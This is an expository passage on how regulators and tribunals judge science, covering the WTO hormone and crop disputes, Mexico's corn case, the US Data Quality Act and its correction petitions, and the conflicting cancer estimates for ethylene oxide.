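Europe's most promising argument was that farmers might misuse the hormones. It had seen scandals over black-market veterinary drugs, and the studies that found the hormones safe all assumed that farmers followed the rules. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel was wrong to treat misuse as irrelevant to a risk assessment. But the only paper Europe had submitted that dealt with misuse systematically offered a theoretical framework and no findings about actual misuse in the United States, Canada or Europe.

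George Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating beef from cattle treated with estrogens as prescribed. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the European Union, which had 371 million people. Because his estimate covered only women, about 190 would be closer, or two or three a year over a 75-year lifetime. The judges set the estimate aside because Lucier had not based it on studies of residues in meat.

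In the benzene case Stevens had required OSHA to show a significant risk. The food safety agreement has no such requirement, and a country may decide to accept no added cancer risk at all. Lucier's figure of one case in a million might therefore have satisfied the agreement if it had come from a proper study of residues.

### How panels use scientists

Panel members seldom have the training to evaluate a toxicology study, so under the agreement they should seek advice from experts chosen in consultation with both sides. A panel can appoint a group to write a joint report or consult scientists individually. The hormones panel consulted scientists individually, under procedures that all the parties had accepted. These experts, who included nationals of each party, answered questions at a joint meeting in February 1997.

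Consulting experts individually lets a panel hear disagreements that a joint report might smooth over. It also leaves people without scientific training to decide which expert to believe, and the Appellate Body gave them considerable latitude. The panel took Lucier's one-in-a-million risk estimate to cover all the estrogen in treated meat, when he meant only the small amount that the treatment adds. It also misreported what its experts said about whether legalizing the hormones would lead to more abuse. The Appellate Body acknowledged both errors but let the findings stand, because it would overturn a panel's view of the evidence only for a mistake serious enough to call the panel's good faith into question.

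### Retaliation and a second assessment

The European Commission (1998) welcomed the appeal ruling, noting that the judges had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions. Europe kept the ban and commissioned 17 studies, but they were not finished by its compliance deadline of May 13, 1999. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year. In the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million, their estimate of the American exports that the ban was blocking. Canada was allowed to retaliate against 11.3 million Canadian dollars of trade, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*.

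The United States then put 100 percent duties on a list of European foods, including Roquefort cheese. Cheese makers had no part in the hormone dispute, and neither did the American importers who had to pay the duties or find other suppliers.

A European scientific committee concluded in 1999 that the natural hormone estradiol could cause cancer, and confirmed this in 2000 and 2002. Europe revised its law in 2003 to ban estradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally, this time under Article 5.7. It then asked the United States to drop the duties. American officials replied that the studies contained little new and showed no risk from eating the meat. They cited favorable reviews from several other countries, including one by a British advisory committee. In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority reported convincing evidence that people who eat more red meat have higher rates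 of certain hormone-dependent cancers, but said it was "currently unknown" whether hormone residues contributed.

### How far a panel may second-guess scientists

Europe brought its own case against the duties that the United States and Canada still imposed over its ban on hormone-treated beef. In March 2008 a panel found that the new evidence was insufficient to justify the ban, and that the two countries were wrong to keep their sanctions without returning to the WTO. The Appellate Body reversed most of these findings in October, in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008).

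The 2008 panel had compared its experts' opinions with Europe's assessment and sided with the opinions it found most convincing. The Appellate Body held that the panel should not have done this. A panel should first identify the science on which the government relied and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source, whether or not most scientists agree. It should then ask whether the government reasoned coherently from that science, and whether the result supports the measure. A panel can therefore think a risk assessment is mistaken and still have to accept it. An American commentary, *Administrative Law Tools and the “Mood” of the Appellate Body decision* (2008), observed that the ruling felt much like administrative law. The word "mood" in its title comes from a 1951 Supreme Court case about how closely judges should examine an agency's evidence.

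The Appellate Body also relaxed the test for provisional measures. The panel had required a "critical mass" of new findings before previously sufficient evidence could be considered insufficient. The Appellate Body thought this too rigid because new research can undermine an earlier assessment without overturning the whole field.

Two of the panel's experts had taken part in the international evaluations that found the hormones safe, which Europe's new assessment criticized. The Appellate Body held that choosing them had denied Europe a fair hearing. The principle seems reasonable, because the experts were in effect reviewing criticism of their own work. But it could make qualified experts hard to find, because few toxicologists know these drugs well and many of those who do have already advised a regulator or a manufacturer.

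After rejecting the panel's reasoning, the judges lacked enough settled facts to decide whether the 2003 ban was lawful, so they told the parties to start another proceeding. Meanwhile, Europe kept its ban and the United States kept its duties, an outcome the US trade office announced under the headline *WTO’s Appellate Body Vindicates Continued U.S. Imposition of Sanctions* (2008).

The two sides settled in May 2009, before anyone ruled on the second assessment. Under the terms announced by USTR (2009), the US trade representative's office, Europe opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tons a year for beef from untreated cattle, rising to 45,000 in the fourth year. In exchange, the United States reduced and later suspended its duties. Exporters in Australia, Uruguay and Argentina then filled much of the quota, and in December 2016 Washington took steps to restore the duties. Europe kept its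 hormone rules throughout, but a 2019 agreement reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tons for American beef, phased in over seven years, according to EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

### Europe's delay over engineered crops

In June 1999 several EU countries announced that they would block approvals of new genetically engineered crops until Europe had stricter rules on labeling and tracing them. Approvals stopped for almost five years. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled in their favor in September 2006.

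The panel found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its own approval procedure, both generally and for 24 of the 27 products the complaining countries had listed. It stated that it was not deciding whether engineered crops are safe. A new crop was illegal in Europe until officials approved it, so regulators could keep it banned without justifying the ban simply by never deciding. When OSHA took years over a chemical, the same inaction left the chemical in use. The agreement's rule against undue delay therefore protects exporters whose products need approval before sale, but it doesn't help consumers when products can be sold until a regulator acts.

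The panel judged the science more directly when it considered six countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved. The bans did not rest on a risk assessment. The countries could not rely on Article 5.7 either, because Europe's scientific committees had assessed the same crops and had not found them dangerous. In the panel's view, this showed that there was enough evidence for an assessment, however cautious the countries wished to be.

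Europe also cited a 2000 United Nations biosafety protocol that lets countries refuse engineered organisms when the science is uncertain. The panel held that it did not have to take account of a treaty that some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined. It again left open the legal status of the precautionary principle.

The EU did not appeal. It had already resumed approvals in 2004, and in 2015 it passed a law allowing member countries to ban the planting of approved crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on farmers. Governments that had struggled to prove the crops were dangerous could now ban planting on these other grounds.

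### Mexico's restrictions on engineered corn

People first domesticated corn in Mexico, and most Mexicans eat it daily. A presidential decree of February 2023 banned engineered corn in dough and tortillas and told agencies to phase it out from all other food and from animal feed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *United States Prevailed in USMCA Dispute Against Mexico on Genetically Modified Corn*. The United States challenged both measures under its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada (USMCA), whose food safety chapter has requirements much like the WTO's. Mexico is the biggest foreign buyer of American corn and bought $5.6 billion of it in 2024. Most of that goes to livestock, so the phase-out threatened far more trade than the tortilla ban.

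Mexico argued that foreign assessments could not settle whether genetically engineered corn was safe for its people, who eat much more corn than Americans do and in less processed forms. This is a legitimate scientific point, since the same residue matters more to someone who eats ten times as much. But it was a reason to assess the risk for Mexican diets, which Mexico had not done. The USMCA panel's *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024) found for the United States on all seven of its claims, holding that Mexico's measures were based on neither international standards nor a suitable risk assessment. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that it address them through such an assessment.

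Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but promised to respect it, according to the news site Opportimes. The government withdrew the measures in February 2025, about six weeks after the decision. USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* presented the withdrawal as a win for American growers. In March Mexico amended its constitution to ban planting engineered corn, an issue the case had not covered.

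### Disguised protectionism and democratic caution

Requiring evidence seems an attractive way to catch protectionism because motives are hard to prove. Any parliament can claim to be protecting public health, but it is harder to produce a sound study showing a danger that does not exist. The requirement also gives foreign farmers, who cannot vote in the importing country, a forum in which to contest the claim.

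There was reason to suspect that Europe's hormone ban was protectionist. Europe had expensive beef surpluses in the 1980s, and its cattle farmers feared cheaper American beef. Meanwhile, it allowed two antibacterial growth promoters, carbadox and olaquindox, in pigs, where it had no surplus, and set no limit on their residues. The Appellate Body agreed that this difference in treatment was unjustifiable. It still refused to infer protectionism, because Europe had forbidden its own farmers to use the hormones and the record showed real public anxiety about drugs in meat.

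The ban failed even though the judges did not believe it was a disguised trade barrier. The test checks for evidence, which protectionist and sincerely cautious governments can both lack. It can also miss protectionism, since a government with good scientists may find a small but real risk in a product it wants to exclude for other reasons.

A deeper criticism is that WTO panels never weigh a product's benefits, so banning a trivial convenience takes as much evidence as banning something valuable. Growth hormones make beef somewhat cheaper and leaner. Voters might reasonably decide that this benefit does not justify even a speculative risk, though they would accept the same risk from a medicine. Citizens also have less recourse against a WTO ruling than against a domestic court's, because one parliament cannot amend a treaty by itself.

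*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement*, a journal article on these cases, defends the appeal judges against such criticism, arguing that their approach to disputes has been rather sensitive. The 2008 ruling supports that view. So does an April 2019 ruling in which the Appellate Body overturned a panel's finding that South Korea's restrictions on Japanese fish after the Fukushima nuclear accident were too strict. The Appellate Body held that the panel had looked only at Korea's numerical radiation limit and ignored its broader aim of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

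Defenders can also point out that the treaty lets a country keep its ban if it accepts retaliatory duties, but some countries can bear those duties more easily than others. The American duties covered European goods worth about 31 cents a year for each person in the EU. Mexico, which sends roughly four-fifths of its exports to the United States, gave way within weeks. A poorer country may also have trouble paying for a risk assessment, although the Appellate Body's willingness to accept one done elsewhere makes this easier.

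### Rulings without an appeal body

The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear a case since December 2019. The Trump administration began blocking appointments in 2017, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers, and the Biden administration kept blocking them. A country that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because no one can hear the appeal. The winner then cannot get permission to retaliate.

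For a government with a contested food rule, this removes much of the threat that Europe faced in 1999. But a powerful trading partner can still raise tariffs without permission and without waiting for a panel to examine the science. The EU, Canada, China and others agreed in 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, but the United States did not join. Panels can still settle disputes when the loser is willing to accept the ruling. Costa Rica, for example, accepted a 2022 ruling against its restrictions on Mexican avocados, which it had defended as protection against a plant disease.

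The appeal judges had also corrected panels that made too much of the scientific judgment themselves. If a panel today made the mistakes of the 2008 hormones panel, a losing country outside the arbitration arrangement could block the ruling but could not get it corrected. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada never provided for appeals, so Mexico could not appeal when it thought the corn panel had misjudged its evidence.

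## The Data Quality Act: petitions to correct the government's science

In December 2000 the US Congress passed the Data Quality Act, which many officials call the Information Quality Act. It lets companies, trade groups and private citizens ask a federal agency to correct published information that affects them, even if the agency has made no rule. A WTO panel, by contrast, examines a country's science only when another government complains about a rule. The cigarette makers had no such way to request a correction when EPA published its report on secondhand smoke, and Philip Morris later helped draft language for the act.

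### Two sentences in a spending bill

The act consists of two sentences in a spending bill of more than 700 pages. The first ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that includes OIRA, to issue guidelines on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of what agencies publish. The second required each agency to write its own guidelines, set up a procedure for correction requests and report the complaints it received. Congress did not define those four terms and held no hearing or debate on the provision.

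In *The Information Quality Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, Copeland (2006) writes that Representative Jo Ann Emerson is generally recognized as the act's sponsor. Some press reports credit Jim Tozzi, a former OMB official who ran the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a group that received money from trade associations and companies. Eight months before the act passed, OIRA's head wrote to Emerson that general rules would add little and might consume significant agency resources. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce expected "a revolutionary impact on the regulatory process", while environmental groups expected a flood of petitions that would slow health and safety rules.

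OMB published its final guidelines in February 2002. They cover almost any facts or data that an agency distributes to the public, including web pages, but not press releases or letters to individuals. They also cover an outside study if the agency presents it in a way that suggests it agrees. Nobody can use the act against claims that a company publishes itself, but a health group can challenge an industry study once an agency relies on it, which partly answers Bero's complaint that the act is useless against industry science.

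Under the guidelines, information is objective if it is accurate, reliable and unbiased, and the agency presents it clearly and completely. An agency may presume that a study is objective if independent experts have reviewed it. A challenger can rebut this presumption only with a persuasive showing in the particular case, so the burden of proof falls on the person seeking the correction.

OMB set a stricter standard for "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Agencies should generally disclose enough about their data and methods for a qualified outsider to reanalyze the same data and get similar results, but no one has to repeat the experiment. OMB let agencies decide which original data the standard covers, because medical records and trade secrets may have to stay private. An agency that cannot release the data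 must test its results especially thoroughly and disclose those tests. An agency could therefore rely on the six-city air pollution study without publishing the participants' records.

A person who wants a correction first writes to the agency, and most agencies promised to answer within 60 to 90 days. A dissatisfied petitioner can then appeal within the agency to someone outside the office that published the information. The guidelines require only as much correction as the agency considers appropriate, so at both stages the agency decides whether a correction is adequate.

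### The drinking water standard and chloroform

For information about risks to health, safety and the environment, OMB told agencies to "adopt or adapt" a standard that Congress wrote for drinking water in 1996. That standard requires EPA to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science and supporting studies" and data from accepted methods. When EPA tells the public about a risk, it must also give, where practicable, a central estimate, upper and lower bounds, and every significant uncertainty.

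The duty to give a central estimate affects agencies that publish only a cautious upper figure, but it is harder to meet than it looks because there can be more than one reasonable estimate. In the veltrane example, three curves that fitted the same rat data put the workers' risk at 2,000, 20 and zero cases per million. If assessors think the first two curves are each 40 percent likely and the third 20 percent likely, the average weighted by likelihood is about 800 cases per million, while the median is 20. The choice between these two estimates matters about as much as many disputes over data. Critics also asked why a standard for drinking water should govern workplaces, air and food, for which Congress had written other laws.

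The best argument for such standards comes from a case about chloroform, which forms when the chlorine used to kill germs in drinking water reacts with decaying plant matter. For a contaminant in water, EPA sets a health goal, at which it expects no harm, and an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. In early 1998 EPA told the public that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a threshold dose, and it suggested a goal of 300 parts per billion. In December it set the goal at zero, its usual choice for carcinogens. It still considered the science behind the threshold strong, but it wanted to consult further, including with its Science Advisory Board.

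The chlorine industry sued, and in March 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the zero goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA*. Judge Stephen Williams held that EPA had to act on the best evidence available when it made the decision, and could not set that evidence aside just because later findings might contradict it, which is always possible.

Williams did not need to judge any toxicology, because EPA had already said which evidence was best and he held it to that statement. The agency could have kept the zero goal by explaining why the evidence for a threshold was too weak, or perhaps by persuading Congress to require zero for all carcinogens. It could not accept the evidence and then ignore it. The sound science requirement kept EPA's leaders from overriding the agency's scientific finding out of caution. It also settled, for one chemical, what Wagner calls the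 rebuttal problem, because EPA had conceded that the evidence displaced its default.

The ruling did not change anyone's water, because the same 1998 rule had set an enforceable limit of 80 ppb for chloroform and three related chemicals combined, and that limit stayed. The ruling held EPA to its science but still left it a wide choice of goals. In 2006 EPA still accepted the threshold, but it set the new goal for chloroform at 70 ppb, less than a quarter of the 300 ppb it had suggested earlier. Both figures start from the same safe daily dose, 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks two liters a day would reach that dose at 350 ppb if water were the only source. In 1998 EPA assumed that drinking water supplied 80 percent of a person's chloroform, which gives 280 ppb, or 300 after rounding. In 2006 it assumed 20 percent, which gives 70 ppb, partly because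 people also breathe chloroform and absorb it through the skin when they shower.

### No right to correct information

Williams could enforce the drinking water standard because Congress had written it into a statute that governs EPA's rules. The salt industry brought the case that largely settled the separate question of whether courts could enforce the Data Quality Act.

In May 2003 the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the Chamber of Commerce petitioned the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency. The agency had publicized two studies as showing that eating less salt would lower everyone's blood pressure. The petitioners thought the effect held only for certain groups and asked for the raw data to check. The agency treated this as a request for government records and refused it. After an internal appeal failed, the petitioners sued.

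In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the 4th Circuit upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. Judge Michael Luttig reasoned that the act only orders OMB to write guidelines and sets out what they must contain, so it "creates no legal rights in any third parties". Because the petitioners had no legal right to the data or to correct information, they had suffered no injury that a court could remedy and lacked standing. Judge Widener, who had thrown out the cigarette makers' suit against EPA in 2002, joined the opinion. The petitioners could not rely on the Shelby Amendment either, because it applied only to grants awarded after April 17, 2000, and the grants at issue were older.

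The trial judge had also reasoned that the guidelines leave the extent of any correction to the agency, so a judge has no standard for finding that the agency corrected too little. The Justice Department had argued the same, although OMB, in the same administration, had written the guidelines. Later cases left some room for argument. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington rejected a cigar company's claim on the narrower ground that OMB had exempted decisions about individual companies from its guidelines. But no petitioner has established a general right to have a court correct an agency's science under the act.

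Supporters of the act regard this as its main defect. The Federalist Society's *Strengthening the Information Quality Act to Improve Transparency and Regulatory Quality* argues that the act has had a negligible effect, largely because no independent body makes agencies comply. Bills in Congress have dealt with other matters. *Senate Report 118-284* describes one that would apply the guidelines explicitly to rules and require agencies to publish the critical facts behind them. Representative Lisa McClain introduced a similar House bill in December 2025, and congress.wiki's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* dates its last action to February 2026.

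### The White House as overseer

With courts playing little role, OMB became the only outside check on how agencies answer correction requests. At first its review was light. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2006) examined nine requests to four agencies and found no sign that OMB's comments had substantially changed the answers.

OMB (2019) told agencies to update their guidelines. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*, agencies were to answer correction requests within 120 days, respond to each argument, show OMB their drafts and assign appeals to people who had not worked on the first reply. The institute, a free-market group that files correction requests, complained in its *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020) that two agencies were not complying. The petition cited OMB's observation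 that agencies often took "a year or more" to reply.

Four years later, under President Biden, OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023) emphasized how much discretion agencies had, though the formal requirements had not changed. An agency could answer a repeated argument with a brief letter, point to an earlier peer review and wait until its next scheduled revision to consider a new study. It had to explain how its original assessment had met the standard for objectivity, but it did not have to prove the assessment right. President Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science" draws on the act again.

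OMB has also tried to set scientific standards for the whole government. Its draft peer review rules, proposed in 2003, would have steered agencies away from reviewers with substantial research funding from the same agency. Scientists objected that this would exclude many university researchers and leave room for industry consultants. The final bulletin, issued in December 2004, relaxed that restriction and let agencies choose their own reviewers. Before an agency publishes influential scientific information, specialists who did not help produce it must review it, though they may work for the agency. Stricter rules, which generally bar the agency's own scientists from serving as reviewers, apply to assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year or that are novel or controversial. Because review by independent outside experts creates a presumption of objectivity,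 the bulletin gave agencies a stronger defense against correction requests.

OMB's second attempt, a bulletin on risk assessment proposed in January 2006, failed. The bulletin would have extended much of the drinking water standard, including central estimates, to risk assessments across the government. OMB asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the draft. In January 2007 the Council's committee called the bulletin "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that OMB withdraw it.

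The committee found that OMB had defined risk assessment too broadly and had applied one set of requirements to very different problems, from toxic chemicals to the failure of engineered structures. It also criticized the draft for tying adverse effects to impaired function or visible disease, when regulators often act on earlier signs. A fall in a blood enzyme after pesticide exposure, for example, is not an illness but can warn of poisoning. OMB had also not first established how well agencies were already assessing risks or what its changes would cost them. OMB dropped the bulletin and in September 2007 issued a memo restating general principles from 1995. It did not have to follow the committee's advice, but it had asked for the review and would have found the result hard to ignore.

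### What the counts show and what they leave out

The expected surge of petitions to correct the government's science did not occur. Agencies reported more than 24,600 correction requests in fiscal 2003, but 24,433 of them asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency to correct flood insurance maps. Another pointed out that the National Archives had misidentified people in a photograph of President Nixon with Elvis Presley.

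OMB counted 85 substantive correction requests in fiscal 2003 and 2004. Agencies denied 45, made full or partial corrections in 10 and handled 13 through other procedures, while 17 were still pending. GAO counted 80 for the same two years. By 2006, 48 of these had led to no change, 22 had led to a change and 10 were still open. More than half of the 80 came from businesses and trade groups. Substantive requests took from one month to more than two years.

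GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2015) found only 87 correction requests from fiscal years 2010 through 2014, about 17 a year. Trade associations and advocacy organizations filed 50 of them, private citizens 16 and businesses 13. Agencies made no correction in 59 cases, though they dealt with 15 of those through another procedure. OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository* notes that OMB did not collect the figures annually between 2019 and 2022, and GAO's recommendation that OMB publish one central summary of requests remains open.

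A high denial rate does not by itself show that agencies are defensive. According to OMB, most serious requests failed because a reasonable scientist could have read the evidence as the agency did. In such cases neither side has made a correctable error, and the petitioner is disputing a judgment.

The act works better for correcting plain factual errors. In October 2025 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an environmental group, asked EPA to stop stating that American companies no longer made or imported PFOA, one of the "forever chemicals", which hardly break down in the environment. PEER's *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026) reported that EPA removed the statement from its website in September 2026, nearly 11 months after the request, and wrote instead that companies may still produce, import and use PFOA. According to PEER, the agency had used the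 false claim as one reason to delay regulation, so correcting even one sentence can affect policy.

Counting requests gives this one the same weight as one about a photograph, or as the chemical industry's petition over ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas. It also misses any effect a request has without a formal correction. In 2003 the Competitive Enterprise Institute dropped a lawsuit over a national climate report after the White House science office offered a disclaimer saying that the report had not gone through its data quality review. GAO raised the less visible possibility that a request filed before an agency starts work on a rule could affect whether or when it starts.

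The petition on atrazine, a weedkiller that American farmers use mainly on corn, shows how hard such influence is to trace. In 2002 Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at Berkeley, reported that male frogs developed ovaries after exposure to 0.1 ppb of atrazine, a thirtieth of the federal limit for drinking water. EPA was reviewing the chemical, and its draft assessment mentioned possible effects on hormones. In November 2002 Tozzi's center, with corn growers and an industry network, filed a correction request. They argued that EPA had not validated any test for hormone disruption, so findings from such tests were not reliable enough to publish as fact.

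EPA addressed the petition in its review of atrazine. In October 2003 it approved atrazine's continued use and wrote that hormone disruption was not yet a "legitimate regulatory endpoint" because the government had no accepted test for it. The petitioners thus won their main point, although this success would hardly register in a count of corrections.

It is less clear whether the petition caused this. A panel of EPA's outside advisers had examined the frog studies that June and found them too inconsistent to prove that atrazine harmed frogs, although good enough to justify more research. EPA might have reached the same position without the petition. But the panel's criticism was a reason to do better studies, while the petition's argument was a reason to ignore an effect until a validated test for it existed, which would make the question depend on how fast the agency developed tests. Congress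 had told EPA to create a screening program for hormonal effects in 1996, and the agency sent companies its first testing orders in 2009, with atrazine on sale throughout.

### 1,4-Dioxane: a denial and a reversal on the same day

The solvent 1,4-dioxane is also a by-product of making some detergent ingredients. It mixes readily with water and is hard to remove from it. EPA evaluated it under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2020 and published a draft supplement in July 2023. The industry's main scientific dispute with the agency resembles the ones over chloroform and formaldehyde. Laboratory animals developed tumors at high doses, and the companies think this happens only when the dose overwhelms the body's ability to break the chemical down.

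In December 2023 the American Cleaning Institute, which represents detergent makers, and the American Chemistry Council filed a correction request asking EPA to reexamine its conclusion about cancer through a systematic review of studies published since 2020. EPA refused in April 2024, saying it had already dealt with the issue in the public comments on its evaluation. The groups appealed in July. In September a panel of three senior officials, responsible for research, information and economic policy, upheld the refusal. In November EPA (2024) made its final finding that 1,4-dioxane presents an unreasonable risk, citing cancer as well as damage to the liver and the lining of the nose.

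EPA did not send the groups the panel's decision until May 28, 2025, eight months after the panel met and four months into a new administration. In it, EPA (2025) explained that two of the three sources the groups called new, Canadian and European reviews, contained no new primary data. The third, a 2023 paper, reported data that the agency had already received as a public comment. EPA also noted that "best available" usually refers to what is available when an assessment is made. Williams had used the same principle against EPA in the chloroform case, but here it helped the agency. EPA also relied on the peer review of its draft, since work that has been peer reviewed is presumed objective under OMB's guidelines.

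On the same day, EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it intended to reconsider the evaluation, including whether the cancer analysis used the best available science. Union Carbide had challenged the evaluation there in December 2024. Nancy Beck, a senior official in the chemicals office, made the statement to the court. She had once worked for the American Chemistry Council, one of the two petitioners.

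In a follow-up letter dated September 3, EPA (2025) said the two documents came from separate processes and promised public comment, and peer review as appropriate, before any change. That explanation is accurate but incomplete. The panel had asked whether the earlier refusal was reasonable, while Beck's office was asking whether to redo the work, and an agency can reasonably answer yes to both. Bergeson & Campbell still listed the reconsideration among EPA's tasks for 2026.

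The two answers show that the correction procedure decided little. The groups made largely the same argument about the cancer evidence both times. A panel of the previous administration's officials rejected it, and an appointee of the next administration agreed to hear it again while a lawsuit was pending. EPA's reason for refusing the request also applies widely, because an agency that has already taken public comments on an assessment and sent it to reviewers can treat most later objections as repeats. The act is therefore least useful for challenging large risk assessments, which were its supporters' main targets, because those get the most review before publication.

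### Screening agency science as courts screen expert witnesses

Some lawyers have wanted judges to check the science that agencies rely on. In *Regulatory Daubert* (2003), Alan Raul and Julie Zampa Dwyer proposed that courts reviewing an agency's rule apply the *Daubert* test, which federal judges use to screen expert testimony. A judge considers, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results and whether the field accepts it.

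The proposal has an obvious appeal. When one sick worker sues a company, the company can ask the judge to exclude an unreliable study. But when an agency bases a rule on the same study, the judge usually defers to the agency, even if the rule costs the whole industry hundreds of millions of dollars. Stricter review might also expose the science charade, because an agency would have to say which conclusions its studies support and which it added out of caution.

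Wagner nevertheless opposed such reforms in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, which appeared in the same journal issue. She doubted that unsound studies regularly influence regulations, and thought public comment, expert advisers and ordinary judicial review already caught most of them. If the dispute is really over how much evidence should displace a protective assumption, testing each study's reliability does not answer that question. In practice, it decides the matter in favor of the less protective side, because every excluded study weakens the agency's case for acting.

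The effect can be large even when the judge makes no mistake about any single study. Suppose five small studies of workers exposed to veltrane, all the same size, each found extra cancers, and each result had a 15 percent probability of arising by chance if the solvent were harmless. A judge who admitted only results with a probability below 5 percent would exclude all five. Yet by the usual method of combining studies, five studies of a harmless solvent would together give a result at least this strong only about 1 percent of the time. An agency that weighed them together would have good evidence that the extra cancers were not due to chance. It would still have to rule out a bias that all five shared, and a skeptical judge could help with that.

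The comparison with a trial also fails in two respects. Judges screen experts partly because jurors may not recognize an impressive witness's bad argument, whereas agencies employ toxicologists and statisticians. And while a verdict against a plaintiff whose evidence fails affects the parties, when an agency's evidence fails, everyone exposed to the chemical usually remains exposed, as with benzene between 1978 and 1987.

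Courts can check science in less drastic ways. The chloroform ruling required only that EPA act on its own finding, and a court can demand that much without deciding which studies to believe. But this check will not catch an agency that describes weak evidence as strong. Outsiders need to see the data to catch that, and the existing rules on access are uneven. The Shelby Amendment covers federally funded research, while companies can often keep the studies they submit to regulators confidential. In a 2004 article, Wagner and Michaels proposed holding private research submitted to regulators to the same openness requirements as public research.

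## Ethylene oxide: one body of evidence and a succession of judges

Manufacturers use ethylene oxide, a colorless gas, to sterilize devices that steam would ruin, such as pacemakers and catheters, and to make antifreeze, plastics and adhesives. Workers who breathe it have higher rates of breast cancer and of lymphoid cancers, which arise in white blood cells. In 2016 EPA estimated how much cancer the gas causes at the far lower levels found in the air around plants. The American Chemistry Council, Texas regulators, an appeals court, President Trump and EPA's current leaders have since judged that estimate or bypassed it.

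### The 2016 estimate

The estimate came from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the EPA program that also assessed formaldehyde. IRIS scientists work out how dangerous a chemical is, and EPA's air, water and waste offices, along with many states, use the result in their rules. The ethylene oxide assessment lasted from 1998 to 2016 and went through public comment and review by EPA's Science Advisory Board.

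IRIS relied mainly on a NIOSH study of more than 17,000 people who worked in sterilizing plants between 1938 and 1986. From it, IRIS derived a unit risk of 0.005, the added chance of cancer for a person who breathes one microgram of the gas per cubic meter of air throughout life. The figure allows for children's greater sensitivity. Lifetime exposure to 0.02 micrograms per cubic meter therefore adds a risk of 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 100 cancers per million people, which is roughly the highest risk EPA usually accepts for the people most exposed to a plant's emissions.

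In 2006, EPA reviewed its 1994 limits for sterilizers using a California estimate of 0.000088. By that estimate, 0.02 micrograms causes fewer than two cancers per million, and EPA concluded that the old limits protected the public well enough. The 2016 estimate made the same emissions look about 57 times as dangerous. EPA now casts doubt on the 2016 value in its Federal Register notice (2026), but it acknowledges there that newer studies of workers had prompted EPA and Texas to replace their older figures.

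### How Texas got a much lower number from the same workers

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality published its own estimate in May 2020. Its slope is roughly 2,000 times lower than EPA's, although the appeals court that later heard the dispute put the difference at about 3,000 times. Texas also used the data on the NIOSH workers, but it fitted a different dose-response model and left out breast cancer.

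The workers' risk seemed to rise quickly at low exposures and then level off. EPA fitted two connected straight lines, the first steep and the second shallower, and used the steep one to estimate the public's risk. Texas used a smooth curve that starts almost flat and steepens as exposure rises.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose workers with 1 unit of exposure have 50 percent more cancer than unexposed workers, and those with 10 units have 60 percent more. A model like EPA's closely fits the first group's result, so one unit adds 50 percent. A smooth exponential curve that starts at zero and passes through the second group's result adds only about 5 percent for one unit. The two estimates differ tenfold with only a tenfold range of exposure, and the real workers' exposures varied much more than that.

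| Estimate | Added cancer risk per microgram | Cancers per million at 0.02 micrograms | Micrograms that cause 100 cancers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2016 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.02 |
| EPA, 2016, with the alternatives in its 2019 memo | 0.001 | 20 | 0.1 |
| California, used by EPA in 2006 | 0.000088 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Texas, 2020 | about 0.0000025 | 0.05 | 40 |

The second row comes from a 2019 EPA memo on how much the agency's own choices had raised its result. Another model that fitted the worker data well would have given a figure up to two times lower. Using the central estimate instead of a cautious upper bound would have lowered the figure by up to three times. EPA calculated that the two choices together could have raised the result up to fivefold. The gap between EPA's number and Texas's is much larger than that.

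EPA's steep line more closely fits the data on low-exposure workers, who most resemble the public. But a group with few cancers can show a large excess by chance, and a model that follows it closely may be fitting noise. Texas also argued that EPA's model predicts more lymphoid cancer deaths among the workers than actually occurred. EPA replied that the comparison is unreliable because people healthy enough to hold a factory job die less often than the general population.

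### Ethylene oxide made in the body

The industry's most interesting objection is that everyone's body makes some ethylene oxide through normal metabolism. Industry scientists have estimated the amount from traces the gas leaves on blood proteins, and it is equivalent to breathing a few micrograms per cubic meter. If the figure is 3 micrograms, that is 150 times the 0.02 micrograms that EPA treats as the limit of acceptable risk. EPA's slope would then imply 15,000 cancers per million people from a gas they cannot avoid making, which critics find hard to believe. They also ask how anyone could detect the effect of a tiny extra amount when people's natural levels differ by far more.

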